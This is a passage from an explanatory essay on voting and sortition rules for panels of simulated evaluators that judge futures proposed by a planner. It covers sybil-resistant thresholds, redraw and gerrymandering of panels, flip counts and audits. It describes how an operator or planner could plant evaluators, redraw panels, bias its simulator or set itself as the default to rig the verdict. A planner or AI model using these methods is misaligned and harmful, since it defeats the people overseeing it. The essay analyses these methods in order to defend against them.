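The rule also approaches majority voting as the electorate grows. Chance matters only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2*c*), which is 3.3 votes at *c* = 0.15. Wagman (2009), in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*, proves this convergence for voters who each independently prefer A with the same fixed probability. Even if that probability is one half, 10,000 voters typically produce a lead of around 100, so the lottery hardly ever affects the result.

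The version for three worlds assumes that evaluators care only about getting their first choice. With *c* = 0.15 and the panel of nine, where four evaluators rank A first, three B and two C, it gives A a 56% chance, B 33% and C 11%. B would beat A and C head to head, but this rule doesn't use second choices. For four or more worlds, Wagman and Conitzer found only an upper bound on the leader's chance and a way to compute good rules case by case.

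### Shared costs and high stakes

The rule for two worlds fails if evaluators can share the cost of extra votes. Suppose each world has two supporters and *c* is 0.15. If A's supporters each cast one extra vote, A leads 4 to 2 and its chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter pays 0.15 and gains 0.30.

Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such coalitions. It makes each vote count for less as a world gains supporters, because a larger group can split the bill more ways. Going from *k* votes to *k* + 1 adds only *c*/*k* to the leader's chance, so a vote of 5 to 2 gives

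0.5 + 0.15 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.66.

This version doesn't approach majority rule, because in a large electorate the leader's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the votes, not the size of the lead. At *c* = 0.15, a 60 to 40 split gives the leader about a 56% chance, whether there are a hundred voters or a hundred million. The leader needs roughly 28 times as many votes as its rival to be certain of winning.

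An operator resembles a rich coalition, since it can pay for any number of votes and may gain far more from the verdict than one evaluator would. The costs don't have to be equal or exactly known, but the designer needs a lower bound on them. If an evaluator costs a dollar to run and the operator would gain a million dollars from A winning, *c* is one millionth. If B then leads A by 500 to 400, the first rule gives B a 50.01% chance. As computing gets cheaper or the stakes rise, *c* approaches zero, and the panel's votes have a substantial effect on the result only when they are unanimous.

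Enlarging the panel doesn't help much, because genuine evaluators cost as much to run as planted ones. The leader is certain to win only when its lead is at least 1/(2*c*), and running that many evaluators costs half of what the operator stands to gain. At 55% to 45%, the lead is a tenth of the panel, so the whole panel has to cost five times the operator's potential gain. A designer could charge a fee on top of the computing cost, but an outside party would have to collect it, because the operator loses nothing by paying itself.

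The guarantee also has a gap for operators who have no vote of their own. Suppose 900 evaluators all prefer B and *c* is 0.0001. B is then certain to win. If the operator plants one A supporter, B's lead is 899 and its chance of winning drops to 59%. A rule that only removes voters' incentives doesn't prevent this, because no genuine evaluator wanted to vote for A.

### A threshold that allows for planted votes

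In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that some votes planted by sybils (fake or duplicate identities) will always get through. Their rules treat the status quo differently from other options. The rules must prevent planted votes from changing it against the wishes of the genuine majority, while still letting genuine voters change it if enough of them agree.

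Suppose that at most a share *s* of all votes is planted. In the worst case for a new world that most genuine evaluators oppose, every planted vote supports it. If exactly half of the genuine evaluators support it too, its share of all votes is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2.

A world with more than this share of the votes must have a majority of the genuine votes. With any lower threshold, the planted votes plus slightly less than half of the genuine ones could be enough to force a change.

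The planted evaluators can also vote against the new world. All its support must then come from the genuine evaluators, who hold 1 − *s* of the votes, and it needs more than (1 + *s*)/2. When *s* is one third, both quantities are two thirds, so the new world falls just short even if every genuine evaluator votes for it.

| Largest possible planted share | Share of all votes a new world must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if all planted votes oppose it |
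|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% (impossible) |

On the panel of nine, suppose that A is the status quo, B is the only proposal, and one evaluator may be planted. B leads 5 to 4. To replace A, B must exceed the threshold of (1 + 1/9)/2, or five ninths. It has exactly five ninths of the votes, so A stays. If the planted evaluator is one of B's supporters, the genuine evaluators are split 4 to 4 and there is no majority for change.

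When there are several proposals, one wins only if it clears the threshold against the status quo and against every other proposal that also clears it against the status quo. If none does, the status quo stays. Conitzer's result for free votes doesn't apply to this rule, because the result covers only rules that treat all options alike and this one favors the status quo.

Shahaf and colleagues have a similar rule for choosing a number. The earlier panel's ideal percentages for later generations are 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 60, 70 and 100. Suppose the current figure is 10 and up to two evaluators may be planted. The median, 40, is above the current figure, so the rule drops the two highest ideals and sets the new figure to the median of the rest, which is 30. If the current figure were 35, it would stay there, because the second median is below 35. The current figure has the same role as the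 fixed target in Todo and colleagues' rules, so an operator can't pick a convenient target after seeing the ideals.

### Missing evaluators

These thresholds assume that every genuine evaluator votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, drop that assumption. Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo. With enough of them to be safe, a new world needs more than (1 + *s*)/2 of everyone on the list, including those who didn't vote. If *m* is the missing share, the genuine evaluators can still bring about a change only when

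3*s* + 2*m* < 1.

If a list of 100 evaluators includes 10 planted ones and 30 missing ones, only 60 genuine evaluators are present. A new world needs 56 votes, so nearly all 60 have to agree. With 35 missing, even a unanimous vote by the remaining 55 isn't enough. Meir and colleagues prove that beyond this limit, no other rule can protect the status quo and still allow change.

If evaluators are missing at random, those who are present represent the rest. The condition then relaxes to 3*s* + *m* < 1, and 41 votes are enough in the example. On a simulated panel, however, evaluators may be missing because their runs crashed or because the operator left them out. An operator that leaves people out will leave out its opponents, so the stricter condition is the appropriate one.

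### Where the ceiling comes from

The threshold depends on an accurate estimate of *s*. If the designer allows for 10% and the operator plants 40%, the planted evaluators need only a quarter of the genuine ones to agree with them to pass the 55% threshold. The median's breakdown point had the same weakness.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. The operator may have written a simulated evaluator's profile, so an auditor would have to trace each sampled evaluator to a real person in some other way. If 100 randomly chosen evaluators all pass such a check, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the panel is planted, and a threshold of 51.5% is enough. This works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which evaluators the auditor will check and can't add evaluators afterwards.

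### The advantage of the status quo

One argument for giving the status quo a special place applies even without planted votes. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo belongs on every ballot, because otherwise whoever sets up the vote can rule it out by listing only new options. In their example, nine voters all rank the status quo second. A new option wins under plurality with four first places, although the other five voters prefer the status quo to it. A planner that proposes only new worlds could get one adopted in the same way.

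A rule that keeps the present arrangement unless a supermajority objects favors it more than a rule that only guarantees it a place on the ballot. If the ceiling on planted evaluators is 20%, a new world that 58% of the evaluators support fails even if nobody has planted any. An operator that prefers the present arrangement may not have to cheat, because the suspicion that somebody might is enough to raise the threshold. Reports of widespread planting would raise it further.

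This bias is easiest to defend when the present is tolerable and a bad change would be hard to reverse, and harder to defend when waiting is dangerous. For a decision about the next few centuries, the status quo is unclear because no option keeps everything as it is now. In practice, the default is whatever happens when the panel rejects every proposal, and someone has to define it. If the planner stays in charge of day-to-day decisions until a proposal passes, its own policy is the default, and the supermajority requirement protects the planner.

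### One draw from a fixed roll

Using a roll that everyone agrees on, with one evaluator for each person, would leave no planted evaluators as long as the records are honest. Any cut-off date for the roll favours some groups over others, but if the date comes before the worlds are known, nobody can choose it to suit a particular world. If simulations take little enough compute, the operator can run everyone on the roll, so it can't skew the panel by choosing its members.

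When the roll is too long, or each evaluator needs a lot of computing to think properly, the panel has to be a sample. A random draw stops the operator from picking members by their verdicts, but only if there is just one draw. Suppose 40% of the people on a long roll prefer A to B. A randomly drawn panel of 25 has a majority for A with probability

Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(25 − *k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 25,

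where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 25. This comes to about 15.4%. An operator that can draw ten panels and keep the one it likes gets at least one majority for A with probability 1 − 0.846^10, or about 81%. Each of the ten panels is a genuine random sample, and an auditor who saw only the chosen one would find nothing wrong with it.

Larger panels make redrawing less useful. With 101 members, a single draw favours A about 2% of the time, and at least one of ten draws does so about 19% of the time. With 1,001 members, the chance that a single draw favours A is below one in a billion. But if A's true support is 49%, even a 1,001-member panel favours A in about 26% of draws, and at least one of ten draws does so about 95% of the time. Close decisions therefore need a ban on redraws, whatever the size of the panel.

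A redraw can look like routine maintenance. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on using citizens' assemblies to govern data, notes that some people selected for an assembly usually drop out. The simulated equivalent is a run that crashes or returns no usable ranking. An operator that decides case by case whether to repeat the run, replace the simulated person or start again with a new panel can make extra draws again. The rules for replacements need to be fixed before the draw, along with the model, the instructions and the reading material.

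If the planner sees the panel before it writes the worlds, it can search for a proposal that pleases those 25 members, even if most people on the roll would reject it. It is safer to fix the roll and the drawing method first, then have the planner submit its worlds, and only then draw the panel. Public dice rolls would be enough for the draw.

### What citizens' assemblies have learned

Organizers of citizens' assemblies run such draws with real people, most of whom turn down the invitation. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) describes how sortition, the choice of representatives by lot, usually works. The organizers invite a random sample of the population and ask those who accept for details such as age, sex and political leaning. They then draw a panel that meets quotas for each group. The quotas correct for some groups volunteering more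 than others, but they also prevent the organizers from giving every volunteer the same chance of selection.

Bailey Flanigan and colleagues had earlier developed algorithms that make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. At least 40 assemblies around the world have used one of these algorithms, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*. One version, called Leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. But volunteers could guarantee themselves a seat by lying about their details.

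In an example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan, a pool of 100 people answers two yes-or-no questions, and a panel of ten must be split evenly on both. Twenty-five people answer yes to both, 25 answer no to both, 49 answer yes then no, and one answers no then yes. To meet both quotas, a panel must include equal numbers of the last two types. Only one person answers no then yes, so at most one of the 49 can be on the panel, and only if that person is too.

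| What the algorithm does | Chance for the person with rare answers | Chance for each of the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the lowest chances (Leximin) | 100% | 2.0% |
| Lowers the highest chance (Minimax) | 19% | 0.4% |
| Balances the two (Goldilocks) | 70% | 1.4% |

Under Leximin, anyone who guesses which combination is rare can claim it and be sure of a seat. Minimax almost removes this advantage but leaves the 49 with hardly any chance of selection. Baharav and Flanigan's method, Goldilocks, minimizes the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In data from real assemblies, it came close to the best possible result on both ratios at once, but it can't do so in this example.

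The same weakness would be worse on a simulated panel, because an operator that writes the biographies can give a planted evaluator whichever rare combination of features the quotas call for. Setting the quotas also creates opportunities for manipulation, because organizers decide which features to balance and how to divide them into categories (*Federated Assemblies*, 2024).

A simulated panel could avoid quotas if the operator were able to simulate everyone on the roll, since nobody would have to volunteer. But Leike's procedure relies on people who agree to write about their lives and convictions. If only some agree, the pool is skewed again and the organizers need quotas again.

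### Making the draw public

Flanigan and colleagues also worked out how to show the public that a draw is fair. The organizers publish an anonymized list of possible panels, usually 1,000. Volunteers can count the panels they are on and divide by the total to get their chance of selection. The organizers then pick one panel live, for example by drawing a numbered ball for each of the three digits in its number.

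The list has to be long enough to represent everyone's chances accurately. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calculates that with a pool of 1,000 people and 10,000 independently drawn panels, there is at least a 99% probability that no one's chance is off by more than 2.5%.

Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't guarantee a fair verdict, because an operator can still decide who sits together. Suppose 400 people in a pool of 1,000 prefer A, and the operator lists 1,000 panels of 25. Each person should appear on 25 panels, which gives A's supporters 10,000 seats in total. The operator can put 13 of them on each of 769 panels and leave them almost entirely off the others. A then has a majority on 77% of the panels, compared with about 15% under a simple random draw. People couldn't detect this by counting their own appearances, because each of them would still be on 25 panels.

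This is gerrymandering again, with panels as the districts. The operator can do it only if it can predict who will support A. Publishing the list before the planner submits its worlds makes that harder, though perhaps not for an operator with good simulations of everyone. Drawing each listed panel independently prevents gerrymandering altogether, and *Maximally Random Sortition* shows that a list made this way leaves the overall process as random as it was before. The public would need some proof that the listed panels were random. For instance, people could watch the organizers roll dice and then recompute the list from the result.

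### How many changes would flip the verdict

Once a panel has voted, an auditor can work out the smallest number of copies, additions or omissions that would have changed the result. The panel of 900 with the same proportions as the panel of nine prefers B to A by 500 to 400. A planted B supporter adds one to B's lead, and so does leaving out an A supporter. Replacing someone's evaluator with a version that favours B instead of A adds two. If *p* evaluators may be planted, *o* people may have been left out, and *v* evaluators may be the wrong version of the person they represent, B's lead is secure as long as

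100 > *p* + *o* + 2*v*.

Suppose the auditor can't trace 60 of the runs to anyone on the roll and finds that 30 people on the roll have no run. In the worst case, all 60 runs supported B and all 30 people's runs would have supported A. Removing the 60 and adding the 30 still leaves B ahead by 440 to 430, so the verdict stands. If the versions of six other evaluators were also in doubt, B's lead could be false.

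The flip count is useful only when compared with the number of doubtful evaluators. If an operator adds 1,000 copies of an evaluator that supports A, B's lead of 100 becomes a lead of 900 for A. Judged by the flip count alone, the rigged verdict looks much sturdier than the honest one, and adding more copies makes it look sturdier still.

The auditor also has to count each kind of change separately, because a rule can resist one kind but not another. Under maximin, copying evaluators never changes the result, but planting a single new one can. Under the Borda count with three worlds, planting or omitting an evaluator can change the lead by up to two points, and altering one can change it by up to four. B leads A by 400 points on the panel of 900, so B stays ahead if up to 199 evaluators are planted or omitted, twice as many as under majority voting.

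With three worlds, a computer can find the exact flip count quickly. With many worlds or unequal weights, the problem can be as hard as the control problems that Bartholdi and colleagues studied. Here the difficulty hinders the auditor, because an operator needs only one set of changes that works, while the auditor has to be sure that no smaller set does. An approximate method can still give the auditor a lower bound. If the method never finds more than twice the minimum number of changes, and it finds 80, at least 40 are necessary.

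### If the planner keeps the records

To find out how many evaluators are doubtful, an auditor has to check the runs against the roll and the roll against the runs. Picking runs at random and looking up each person on the roll exposes planted evaluators and people with more than one run. Picking names from the roll at random and looking for their runs exposes omissions. Neither check has to be large. If an operator flips the verdict of the panel of 900 by adding 101 copies, the copies make up a tenth of the enlarged panel, so tracing 30 random runs would turn up at least one copy about 96% of the time. Checking 30 random names would expose an operator that left out 101 people about as often.

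Altered versions are harder to catch. It takes only 51 of them to make A win. Thirty random checks would include at least one about 83% of the time, but the auditor would also have to recognize it as altered.

All of these checks fail if the operator supplies both the runs and the roll, because it can invent a person for every planted evaluator. When the operator is also the planner, someone else has to keep the roll. A civil registry could do this, and people could confirm that they are on it. The random numbers for the draw would also have to come from an outside source. To verify a run, the auditor would repeat it with the same model, inputs and source of randomness, on computers the planner doesn't control, and check that the ranking matches.

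Rerunning a simulation confirms only that it produced the recorded verdict. If the planner built the simulator, the planner could bias every evaluator slightly towards A without planting or omitting anyone. Each run would still correspond to a real person and reproduce exactly, and the flip count might be very high. To check for this bias, the auditor would have to ask the people being simulated. They could tell whether their simulations answer everyday questions as they would, but a simulator could be accurate on those questions and still be biased about whole futures, which people may be unable to judge for themselves.
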